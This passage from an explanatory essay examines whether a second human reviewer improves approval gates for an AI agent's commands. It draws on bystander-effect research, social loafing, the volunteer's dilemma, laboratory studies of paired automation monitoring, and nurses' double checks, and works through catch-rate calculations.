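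The two reviewers may not slacken equally. If the first still catches 70% of mistakes and the second barely looks, catching only 10%, the pair catches 73%. The arrangement becomes dangerous when each reviewer relies on the other, the first expecting the second to catch mistakes and the second assuming the first already has. If both drop to 40%, the pair catches 64%, less than the 70% a single reviewer would catch alone.

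Sah and Stiglitz showed that reviewers who want the best outcome have no reason to change their votes because of the committee's rule, provided that each approves good projects at least half the time and bad ones at most half the time. The reviewers in this example meet that condition. But the result concerns how people vote on the information they have, and doesn't address how hard they will work to get it.

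*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team whose members each choose how carefully to check. Careful checking takes effort, and everyone suffers the same penalty if an error gets through. As the team grows, each person's effort makes less difference to the outcome, so everyone checks less carefully. Whether the team as a whole gets worse at catching errors depends on how quickly the effort of checking rises as a person tries to miss less.

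If halving one's miss rate always takes the same amount of extra effort, Cheng's equations imply that a team of any size misses as much as one person. Two partners who slacken equally would each see their catch rate fall from 70% to 45%, which is the break-even point. If further improvement gets harder more quickly than this, slackening saves less effort, so people do less of it and the pair beats one person. If it gets harder more slowly, the pair does worse. Reviewers in the model care only about the penalty and their own effort, so it leaves out pride, habit and a supervisor who checks their work. The model shows that a second reviewer can be useless or harmful even when everyone behaves rationally, but not how often this happens.

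### Sagan's shrinking guards

In Sagan's illustration of shirking among nuclear guards, as Bunn describes it, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are 60% effective each, three are 45%, and six are 0%. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, its effectiveness is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*, where *e* is the effectiveness of each of the *n* guards. The table compares the results with those of Bunn's two milder versions.

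| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 90.4% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 76% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 0% | 91.2% | 99.5% |

The second guard helps in every column, even though Sagan chose his figures to show how redundancy can backfire. With his figures, the third guard makes the force slightly less effective, the fourth reduces it almost to the level of one guard, and the fifth takes it well below that. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, summarise the illustration as a gain for crews of two or three and a loss for larger ones. That is right for the 70% reviewers used here, since four of them would catch only 68.4% if each added reviewer lowered everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points.

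Bunn found the collapse to zero implausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't think the guards are useless. He also sketched a curve in which adding guards makes each one more effective at first. In that version, one guard is only 10% effective, but nine together are almost certain to succeed.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* turns Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation of a guard force that grows whenever people feel unsafe. Shirking made the force inefficient, but infiltration by the attackers was what made security fall as the force grew. The simulation assumes that infiltration becomes easier as the force outgrows its supervisors, so it doesn't show how likely this is.

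In practice, two reviewers may each be less careful than they would be alone, and they may also make the same mistakes. When both happen, it takes less of either to cancel the benefit of the second reviewer. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 70% of problems. If the pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5, each reviewer must still catch at least 58% for the pair to do better, compared with 45% if their errors were independent. If each caught only 55%, the pair would catch about 67%, slightly less than one reviewer working alone.

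## Why would a person check less carefully when others check too?

A reviewer may check less carefully when a colleague is also checking because they feel less responsible, or because careful reading takes time that is wasted if the colleague would have caught the problem anyway. Psychologists have mostly studied the sense of responsibility, while economists have mostly studied the incentive to save time.

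### The seizure experiment

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and the press reported that 38 witnesses had watched without helping. That account, which later research has questioned, prompted the psychologists Darley and Latané to ask whether the number of witnesses could itself explain why nobody acts. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings. In one, the speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what the other listeners were doing. An assistant was sitting down the hall, and the experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room.

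Some students believed that they were the only listener. Others believed that one or four more people could hear.

| Listeners, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Chance that at least one listener reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 84% |

The last column assumes that listeners act independently. If each reports with probability *P*, the probability that at least one of *n* reports is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*, the same calculation as for joint approval. The victim's chance of getting help hardly changed, although each person was far less likely to act in larger groups.

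That near-perfect balance is partly luck. With 13 students in the largest group, 31% means four people. If three had reported, the estimate for five listeners would be 73%, and if five had, it would be 91%. The balance also depends on when it is measured. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had reported, but none of those who thought four others were listening had. An approval gate holds the action until the reviewers answer, so a slow objection can usually still stop it, but not on a system like GitHub's, where the first reviewer to respond decides.

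The same drop would be disastrous if one approval were enough to proceed. Both people would have to object to block an action, and two people who each object 62% of the time both object only 38% of the time.

Darley and Latané suggested three reasons why a witness in a group might not help: responsibility is shared, any blame is shared, and someone else may already be dealing with the problem. All three could occur to an engineer who sees a colleague's name on the same request.

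Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought that they were still trying to decide what to do. Those who had believed that others were listening said this had not affected their behaviour. Asking reviewers whether a colleague makes them less careful is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

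### When do groups help more, and when less?

Many experiments since then have found that a person is less likely to help when others are present, as *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) notes. This meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, also found that the effect shrinks, and can even reverse, when the emergency is dangerous.

In an earlier experiment led by Peter Fischer, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to The Psychologist, when the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with another apparent participant did. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%. If two people each help at these lower rates, independently, the woman has about a 12% chance of help against the small man, compared with 50% from one person alone, and a 64% chance against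 the large man, compared with 44%. So the group can do much worse than one person, and here it did so when the danger looked mild. This is a bad sign for approval gates, because a harmful command often looks routine.

It also matters whether bystanders can see or talk to each other. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reanalysed a 1981 review of more than fifty studies after correcting a small arithmetical error. In studies where group members knew about each other but couldn't communicate, victims got help 82% of the time from a lone bystander and 89% of the time from a group. When bystanders could see or talk to each other, larger groups were no more likely to help than smaller ones, and on some tests groups did worse than individuals.

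The 89% is an estimate. Those groups, like Darley and Latané's, contained only one real person, so the reviewers calculated what a full group would have done by assuming that its members acted independently. But Stalder found the same pattern in studies of emailed requests for help, two of which used real groups. As the number of recipients grew, each one became less likely to help, but the sender became more likely to get help from somebody.

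The usual explanation is that people who can see each other have more reasons to do nothing. They may take everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, or worry about looking foolish. People who can't see each other only feel that responsibility is shared, and Stalder suggests this may be too weak to outweigh the advantage of having more people who could act. If this carries over to approvals, second approvers should check less carefully when they can see the first decision than when they can't, because a colleague's approval is a very clear sign that the colleague saw nothing wrong.

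*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in security footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts, and the odds of this were about 10% higher for each additional bystander. The footage can't prove that the additional bystanders caused the increase, and the analysis didn't measure whether each individual held back.

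In *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied footage of 81 assaults in Copenhagen. Each bystander was less likely to step in when more were present, though the researchers had expected people to be bolder in larger crowds. Somebody still intervened in 85% of the incidents.

Liebst and colleagues suggest that some bystanders to a fight may stay back because they can see that others are handling it, not because they are apathetic. The scenes had 18 bystanders on average, and earlier footage suggested that about three peacemakers are enough for a typical fight. A reviewer who skips a request that a colleague has already refused is just as sensible, so a fall in individual effort isn't always a fault.

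Personal ties mattered much more than numbers. The odds of intervening were about 20 times higher for someone who knew a person in the fight than for a stranger. Levine and Crowther's *The Responsive Bystander* (2008) found that a larger group can encourage people to step in, depending on how they are connected to each other and to the victim. By analogy, an engineer whose own training run is among the two thousand pods may be a better second reviewer than a stranger from another department.

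All of this research is seriously limited as a guide to approvals. Darley and Latané tested whether students who could hear that something was badly wrong would act. A reviewer usually has to find the problem first, and few people who have noticed that a command will destroy a colleague's work would approve it anyway. The bigger danger is that reviewers put too little effort into checking to notice the problem.

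### Social loafing

Around the start of the twentieth century, the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope. If one person pulled with 100 units of force, two together pulled with about 180 instead of 200. Part of the loss could have come from poor timing. Schimmel and Daniel, in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, describe a 1974 experiment in which Alan Ingham and colleagues removed this factor by blindfolding people and telling them that others were pulling on the same rope when nobody was. People still pulled less hard, so at least some of the loss came from reduced effort.

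An extra person helps less in approving a command than in pulling a rope, because a second reader adds only what the first reader missed, while each person's pull adds to the total however hard the others pull.

In a 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies of social loafing, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams found that people loafed more when nobody could identify their contribution, when their work duplicated someone else's, and when they expected their partner to do well. Karau and Williams proposed that people work hard when they expect their effort to affect a result they care about. Each of the three conditions weakens that expectation.

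Joint approval can easily meet all three conditions. Both reviewers read the same command, and the partner may well be a respected senior engineer. The system normally records who approved, but not who read the list of pods and who only clicked, so the record doesn't make each reviewer's contribution identifiable.

A reviewer may be especially likely to check less carefully when their partner is more capable and one objection is enough to block an action. Norbert Kerr and Steven Bruun found in 1983 that if a group's score depended only on its best member, the weaker members tried less hard. Joint approval is similar, since a harmful command is stopped if the more capable reviewer spots it. A junior engineer paired with an expert might reasonably feel unnecessary.

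Darley and Latané found no sign of this in their seizure experiment. They told five students that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward, and all five still reported the seizure. But five people are too few to settle the question, and judging a command takes skill that fetching an experimenter does not.

Working with others can also make people try harder. People who expect a partner to do badly at a task they care about work harder to make up for it, an effect psychologists call social compensation. An engineer paired with a colleague known to be careless may read more closely than usual. But then one person does most of the checking, and the arrangement fails if that person decides to trust the colleague.

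Social facilitation is the tendency to do simple, practised tasks better when other people are present. Their presence tends to make people worse at complex or unfamiliar tasks, and working out what an unusual command would do to a computing cluster is closer to that kind of task. Facilitation therefore probably won't do much to offset loafing when people review high-stakes actions.

### The volunteer's dilemma

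People may also check less because the effort isn't worth it to them. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modelled this as a game and linked it to Darley and Latané's diffusion of responsibility. Each of *N* people decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. Anyone who acts gives up *c*. If at least one person acts, everyone receives a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*. If nobody acts, nobody receives anything. For reviewers, acting means reading the request carefully, and the benefit is avoiding a disaster.

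Someone who acts is sure to end up with *b* − *c*. Someone who doesn't act receives *b* unless all the others also fail to act. If each of the others stays idle with probability *q*, this is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)) on average. In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, because otherwise everybody would prefer the same one. Setting them equal gives

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)),

and the chance that all *N* people stay idle is

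*q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

A person alone always acts, because the benefit *b* is larger than the burden of acting, *c*. If *c* is a tenth of *b*, the chance that nobody acts is 1% with two people, 3.2% with three and 7.7% with ten, and it approaches 10% as the group grows. In this model, each added person makes the others less likely to act and makes it more likely that nobody does.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, ran the game in a laboratory with groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups ended up with no volunteer less often, while the theory predicts that this should happen more often. This matches the pattern in the email studies.

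The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always acts and the others never do. Nobody has a reason to change as long as everyone knows who will act, and appointing a single approver establishes that.

### What happens if reviewers can miss things?

Diekmann's model assumes that checking takes every reviewer the same effort and that a failure harms them all equally. It also assumes that they can't see whether a colleague has checked, and that nobody gets credit or blame individually. The most doubtful assumption is that one careful check always succeeds. If it did, a second check would be a waste, so it isn't surprising that people in the model avoid making one.

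Suppose instead that a careful reviewer catches 70% of harmful actions, independently of the others, and that a reviewer who doesn't check catches none. Checking then raises the chance of avoiding disaster by 70% of the chance that all the others miss the harmful action. The table compares the two versions when the effort of checking offsets a tenth of the benefit of avoiding disaster and one objection blocks the action.

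| Reviewers | Perfect checks: each reviewer checks | Perfect checks: group catches | 70% checks: each reviewer checks | 70% checks: group catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| 3 | 68% | 96.8% | 89% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 92.3% | 28% | 88.5% |

When reviewers are fallible, both members of a pair check with full care. Each knows that the other misses 30% of problems, so a careful check gains 70% × 30% = 21% of the benefit. That is more than the effort of checking, which equals 10% of the benefit. Adding a third reviewer makes everyone slightly less careful but still helps. Ten reviewers do worse than two but better than one.

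The result depends on careful checks taking little effort compared with their benefit. With these reviewers, a pair does worse than one person once the effort exceeds about 38% of the benefit. Checks can pass that threshold even when a mistake would be disastrous, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance which requests are harmful. Suppose a careful reading takes five minutes, and a reviewer would give up 500 minutes, about a working day, to avoid having approved something terrible. If one request in 100 is harmful, the average benefit of reading a request is only five minutes, the same as the time it takes. A purely selfish reviewer wouldn't read such requests even when working alone.

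The biggest difference between emergencies and approvals is that someone who hears a seizure knows help is needed, while a reviewer repeatedly looks for a problem that usually isn't there. Sending only the riskiest actions to reviewers raises the benefit of each check, so adding a second reviewer is less likely to make both check less carefully.

### Committees that don't do the reading

Economists have found similar problems in juries and committees. In *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (2003), Kaushik Mukhopadhaya showed that when paying attention takes effort, a larger jury can reach worse decisions than a smaller one, because each juror relies on the others to follow the evidence. Condorcet's theorem leaves out this effect because it assumes that every voter pays attention.

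In *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (2004), Nicola Persico asked which voting rule gives committee members the best reason to inform themselves. A member's information affects the outcome only if that member's vote is decisive, and the voting rule determines how often this happens. Persico found that requiring unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough.

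If each reviewer catches 70% of harmful actions, an objection to one under joint approval with two people changes the outcome only when the partner has missed the problem, which happens 30% of the time. With three people, it changes the outcome 9% of the time. Under majority approval with three, it does so when the other two disagree, or 42% of the time. Under any-one approval with two, it does so when the partner also objects, or 70% of the time. Joint approval therefore gives each reviewer the least reason to read carefully, even though it catches the most harmful actions when everyone does.

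## What happens when paired checkers are tested in the laboratory?

Psychologists have given people the same checking task alone and in pairs to test whether people check less carefully with a partner, and whether two people still catch more problems than one. In most of these experiments, a pair succeeds if either member spots the problem, just as either reviewer can block an action under joint approval.

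### Two people and an automated aid

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. Students flew a simulated aircraft with a computer aid that prompted them to respond to gauges and map markers. According to Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. The aid failed to announce six events that needed a response and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

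Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, counting individuals and pairs together. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either figure. If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 events out of six, so the pairs did far worse than two independent checkers would.

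The co-pilots were badly placed to help, though, because only the pilot could press the buttons. A co-pilot who noticed a mistake had to speak up, and co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do. The experimenters did not measure how often either person looked at the gauges, so loafing, distraction and poor communication could each explain the result. The experiment is better evidence about a busy adviser than about a second approver with a veto.

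Training helped more than having a partner did. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students who had the usual training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made a significant difference.

Skitka also ran an experiment in which 80 students worked alone, some with the aid and some without. Of the six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid still raised overall accuracy from about 84% to 89% because it was usually right. An automated classifier that screens an agent's commands could similarly make the people who review commands after it more accurate on most requests and less accurate on the ones it misses.

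### Cross-checks in a simulated chemical plant

In a Berlin experiment, Cymek and colleagues (2016) measured how thoroughly people checked automated diagnoses. Thirty-six people, all but one of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals by doing mental arithmetic, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two pieces of raw data. Some people were solely responsible for all three tasks. Others believed they shared the monitoring with a partner at the next workstation and that only the pair's joint result would count.

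The system made 144 diagnoses. People working alone fully checked 112 of them on average, and people in pairs checked 85 each, about a quarter fewer. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125.

The difference between the pairs' 125 checks and the individuals' 112 was not statistically significant (*p* = .18). If pairs and individuals covered the same number, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 18% of the time. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person, which is more than the result supports. People working alone left 22% of the diagnoses unchecked. Two independent people working at that rate would both skip 4.9%, so together they would cover about 137. The best estimate is therefore that a pair gained 13 checks instead of 25, and so lost about half of the benefit to loafing.

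That estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the pair's gain, calculated from the published test, runs from about 6 fewer checks than one person to 31 more, so it includes both no gain and the full gain of 25. The published figures also suggest that the test counted each pair's score twice, once for each member. If it did, the true interval is even wider. With so few people, a non-significant result can't show that the gain was zero.

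The shortfall seems to have come from reduced effort rather than from partners checking the same diagnoses. Two people who each check 59% of the diagnoses independently would together cover about 119 of them, and the pairs covered slightly more than that.

Pairs covered clearly more than individuals for about the first eight minutes. Then people working alone began to check slightly more and people in pairs slightly less, and the pairs' advantage almost vanished for most of the remaining session. This is worrying for approvers who will work together for months.

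People in pairs rated their motivation about as highly as people working alone did, even though they checked less. The automated system never failed during the session, so the experiment measured vigilance but not how many failures a pair would catch.

### Does it help if each person expects feedback?

Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already used a similar simulation with 46 people. Members of pairs checked less than people working alone and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The experimenters told another group of pairs that they would track each person's monitoring and report it back afterwards, and people in that group loafed less.

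*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments comparing pairs with people working alone. Partners who expected only their team's performance to count individually found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and together they did no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, so their pairs did better than individuals.

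A 25% loss was surprisingly enough to cancel the pair's advantage. If partners miss failures independently, a loss of that size cancels the advantage only when a person working alone finds at least 89% of the failures. People working alone may have found that many, leaving a second person little to add. Otherwise, either the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the pairs had an advantage too small for the experiments to detect.

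The feedback was due only after the session, so expecting it was enough to change how people worked. This fits the older finding that people loaf more when nobody can identify their contribution.

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one. However, small studies often miss real differences. If pairs really do gain 13 checks, for example, most experiments the size of the 2016 one would still find no significant difference.

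### One inspector after another

In all of these experiments, partners worked at the same time. Approvals often happen in sequence, and the second person may see what the first one decided. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people looked for errors in a document that somebody else had already checked. The second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable.

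In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) had 84 trainees, researchers and instructors in materials testing search real ultrasonic images for flaws in metal components. Inspectors who expected a colleague to repeat their work put in as much effort as inspectors working alone. Bertović told some of the second inspectors that the first was very experienced, expecting them to put in less effort, but they did not. They could probably see that the first inspector was not very good, since the first inspection had found only 66% of the flaws.

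Cymek and Manzey returned to the simulated chemical plant in 2022, with two people checking product quality one after the other. As Cymek recounts, neither inspector loafed when the second could not see the first's results. When the second could see the results of a highly reliable first inspector, the second checked much less. The second inspectors did not use the time they saved to work harder on their other tasks. Pairs still found more defects than individuals under both arrangements, so the drop in checking did not cancel the benefit of having a second inspector.

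### Searching for rare targets

Cymek then tested a task closer to reading mammograms or screening luggage. People looked for the letter E in grey, speckled images that also contained the letter F. Each image was blurry except for a small window that moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of the image each person examined and for how long. Only 32 of the 320 images contained an E, and there were 36 Es in all. The frame around the images changed colour when someone took too long, but they could keep searching.

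In the first experiment, the second check was blind. Of the 60 participants, 20 worked alone, 19 believed they were the first inspector of a pair, and 21 believed they were the second. A person working alone found 39.8% of the targets, and a pair found 70.9%. People in pairs showed no sign of loafing, since they searched for about as long as people working alone and covered about as much of each image.

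The pairs even seem to have beaten two independent people, who should together find 1 − 0.602² = 63.8% of the targets if each misses 60.2%. (The paper prints 64.93%, but its own formula gives 63.8%.) The members of pairs were somewhat better individually than the people working alone, which could easily be luck with groups this small. The first inspectors found 49.7% of the targets and the second inspectors 45.6%. Two independent people with those rates would together find 72.6%, slightly more than the pairs did, so the result doesn't mean that partners inspired each other.

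The partners' misses were therefore only weakly correlated, at below 0.1. Wolfe (2024) offers a likely explanation from another search task, in which the same target appeared twice. Misses were mostly random, so people often found a target on the second look after missing it on the first. If some targets had been too hard for a person to see, that person would have tended to miss them both times.

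The partners' independence also helped. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek calculated each pair's score afterwards from two people who had worked separately. *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a similar result. In experiments with simulated airport and mammogram screening, Corbett and Munneke combined the judgements of two people who did not know they were working together, and detection improved greatly. A second engineer would add much less if both engineers read the same false summary.

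The pairs in Cymek's experiment also raised more false alarms, 3.0 over the whole session compared with 1.6 for one person. But they found about 11 more targets, or about eight for each extra false alarm. In the earlier example of 1,000 agent requests, a second reviewer added about 22 false blocks for each extra catch. The results differ mostly because Cymek's inspectors hardly ever flagged harmless items, while the reviewers in the example blocked 5% of harmless requests.

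### What changes when the second inspector can see the marks?

In Cymek's second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Cymek had scripted these marks to imitate an excellent partner who suddenly gets tired, with every target marked in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last.

Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.9 seconds, and people working alone 7.6 seconds. Second inspectors were significantly faster than first inspectors, but not significantly faster than people working alone. Much of the gap between first and second inspectors may have come from the first inspectors, who knew a colleague would see their work and perhaps tried harder.

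Second inspectors were also much more reluctant to mark anything themselves. They raised 0.4 false alarms on average over the session, compared with 1.6 for people working alone and 3.8 for first inspectors. At an approval gate, such reluctance would reduce false blocks, but it could also stop a reviewer from voicing a vague suspicion.

In the last quarter, when the marks stopped, second inspectors found 33.9% of the targets, close to the 35.7% that people working alone found. Combining each second inspector with a first inspector gave 67.3%, while two independent people at the solo rate for that quarter would find 58.6%. The paper compares the pairs with 62.8% instead, because it uses the solo rate for the whole session. The pairs kept their advantage even though the second inspectors searched more quickly than the first.

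The combined score is somewhat artificial. Cymek added the targets that first inspectors actually found to those that second inspectors found on the same images without seeing any marks. In a real open check, the second inspector would have seen the first one's marks. The real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets, so a second inspector who saw their work might have noticed the misses and searched harder, as Cymek suggests. A second inspector could also have removed a correct mark, which the combined score doesn't allow for.

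Blind and open pairs found almost the same share of targets in the last quarter (70.2% and 67.3%), but the comparison is weak because they took part in separate experiments.

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people look for misrouted trains in a simulated control room for 32 minutes. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a colleague's result, because partners who work together can also talk each other out of a correct answer. It also compared pairs only with other pairs, so it can't show that either kind is more accurate than one person checking alone.

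Overall, the experiments support blind checks, mainly because the second person puts in more effort without seeing the first result. No laboratory comparison has yet shown that hiding the first result makes a large difference to how many errors a pair catches.

### A robot as the first inspector

The first reviewer at an approval gate may be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects, again using a small sharp window that moved with the mouse. Half of them worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with its findings marked in red. The robot seemed to find every defect for the first three quarters of the session, then missed five.

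Of those five defects, people working alone found 4.2 on average and people working with the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent the same time searching and covered the same share of each board. Both said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's partners moved the mouse over the boards as before but thought less about what it revealed.

If that is right, records of how long reviewers take would not have exposed the problem. Watching for very quick answers, as IMDA advises, would catch a reviewer who clicks without opening the list of pods, but not one who scrolls through the whole list without paying attention.

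The evidence for the effect is fairly weak. The paper reports a *p*-value of .029, apparently from a one-sided test, which checks only for worse performance with the robot. A two-sided test would give about .07. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers predicted worse performance in advance, but the result still needs to be replicated with more people.

Besides loafing, the rarity of new defects could also explain why the robot's partners missed some. They had found nothing new for three quarters of the session, while people working alone found defects throughout. People tend to miss targets that they rarely see, even when they work alone. A second approver also sees few targets, because a good first reviewer removes most of the harmful requests. The second approver may then miss a larger share of those that remain without feeling any less responsible.

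People noticed less when they worked with the robot, but the team would still have done far better than a person alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If its partner left those marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five, together they found about 98%, compared with about 80% for people working alone. On average, 1.7 defects got past the team, but only 0.8 would have if the partner had searched as well as someone working alone. The drop in vigilance therefore roughly doubled the number of missed defects. For an action that could destroy weeks of work, that doubling matters more than the small change in the team's overall catch rate.

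### Where does loafing cancel the gain?

The table compares the experiments for which we can work out what two independent people would have achieved. The figures are shares of diagnoses checked for the plant experiment and shares of targets found for the other two.

| Experiment | One person alone | Each member of a pair | The pair together | Two independent people at the solo rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
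| Chemical plant, partners working at the same time | 78% | 59% | 87% | 95% |
| Rare targets, blind second check | 40% | 50% and 46% | 71% | 64% |
| Rare targets, open second check, last quarter | 36% | 44% and 34% | 67% | 59% |

Loafing reduced the benefit of pairing most when two people monitored a reliable machine at the same time, had other work to do, and expected only a joint result. In the 2018 experiments it left pairs with no detectable advantage, and in the 2016 experiment it probably removed about half of the advantage. In sequential quality checks at the simulated plant, the second inspector loafed, but the pair still did better than one person. In the search for rare targets, pairs did about as well as two independent people, or slightly better.

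The difficulty of the task probably explains much of this. One diligent person can completely verify an automated diagnosis by opening two pieces of data, so a partner's work can seem like a waste of time. Someone searching for a faint letter in a noisy image knows they may have missed it, so they have good reason to want a second checker, like the fallible reviewers in the volunteer's dilemma.

Having other tasks to do may also matter. The people who loafed most were also doing arithmetic and operating valves. Cymek suggests that a heavy workload encourages people to leave the shared task to their partner, but no experiment has compared the same shared task with and without other work. The simulated plant and the letter search differ in so many ways that we can only guess why their results differ.

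An engineer who approves an agent's requests partly resembles both groups. Approvals usually interrupt other work, and the agent is usually right, as in the chemical plant. But it can be hard to judge whether an unusual command is harmful, so one careful reader will miss things, as in the letter search. A second approver is therefore likely to help more with difficult requests than with routine ones, where each person can reasonably assume the other would notice anything wrong.

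### Students, short sessions and scripted partners

Most of the participants were students, who received course credits or a small payment. Missing a letter E had no serious consequences, so they may have loafed more than professionals would. Bertović's trainees and instructors, who knew materials testing, showed no loafing. However, expertise didn't prevent automation bias in a companion study to Skitka's experiment, where pilots flying in two-person crews still showed it. That study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

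The laboratory may also make people more careful than usual, because they know they are being recorded. The sessions lasted between half an hour and an hour and a half, too short for people to get very bored or for two colleagues to develop habits. Linda Onnasch, who worked on the robot experiment, told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, that people tend to lose much more motivation in longer shifts of routine work with little feedback. The pairs' advantage in the chemical plant experiment faded over 48 minutes, which gives her view some support.

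Harmful actions are probably rarer at a real approval gate than targets were in these tasks. In Cymek's experiments, one image in ten contained the target, an E, while breast screening finds about three to five cancers per 1,000 cases. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests in a row may miss more than Cymek's inspectors did, and a partner with the same experience will be no more alert.

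The scripted partners were also unrealistic. They were nearly perfect and then failed abruptly, which gives a second inspector a reason to relax just before the failure. A real colleague makes scattered mistakes, and noticing them can make people check harder. On the other hand, participants barely knew their partners and could not come to an understanding with them. Two engineers who review each other's requests every week can learn that neither looks very closely, and each may find it awkward to be the first to start checking more carefully.

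## Do second checks work among nurses, radiologists and programmers?

Nurses, radiologists and programmers check each other's work for years rather than for an hour in a laboratory, and a mistake they miss can injure someone. Researchers have studied nurses the most. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before one of them gives them to a patient.

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026), Johanna Westbrook calls on hospitals to stop requiring most of these checks. She directs a research centre on health systems and safety at Macquarie University in Sydney and led two of the main studies on the subject.

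### What nurses do on the ward

In the first study, published in 2021, observers followed 298 nurses at a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double check for most drugs. The second nurse was supposed to check the order, the calculation and the prepared drug without hearing the first nurse's answers. Observers recorded how the nurses did each check. A reviewer who didn't know what kind of check the nurses had done then compared each dose with the child's chart.

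The policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did 36 of these checks (1%) independently. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse told the other something about what to expect, which made it an open check. They skipped or didn't finish the other 6.5%.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, describes a typical open check in *Independent Double Checks* (2019). A nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, says that it is five units of insulin, and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague now expects to see five units. An engineer who asks a colleague to approve "the clean-up of the idle pods" similarly leads the colleague to expect that the pods are idle.

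The required double checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. The observers found about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. These numbers are high because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing.

However, the checks may still have reduced errors. Only 231 doses went without a complete check, so the comparison is imprecise. After adjusting for 13 features of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the researchers estimated that a double check lowered the odds of an error by 11%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase.

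The nurses also chose which checks to skip. Zhao, Liu and colleagues reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026) and found that nurses tend to skip a check when they see little risk, are busy or have no second nurse free. If the Sydney nurses skipped checks mainly on easy doses, those doses would have had fewer errors anyway, which would hide some of the benefit of checking.

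### Checks that nurses chose to make

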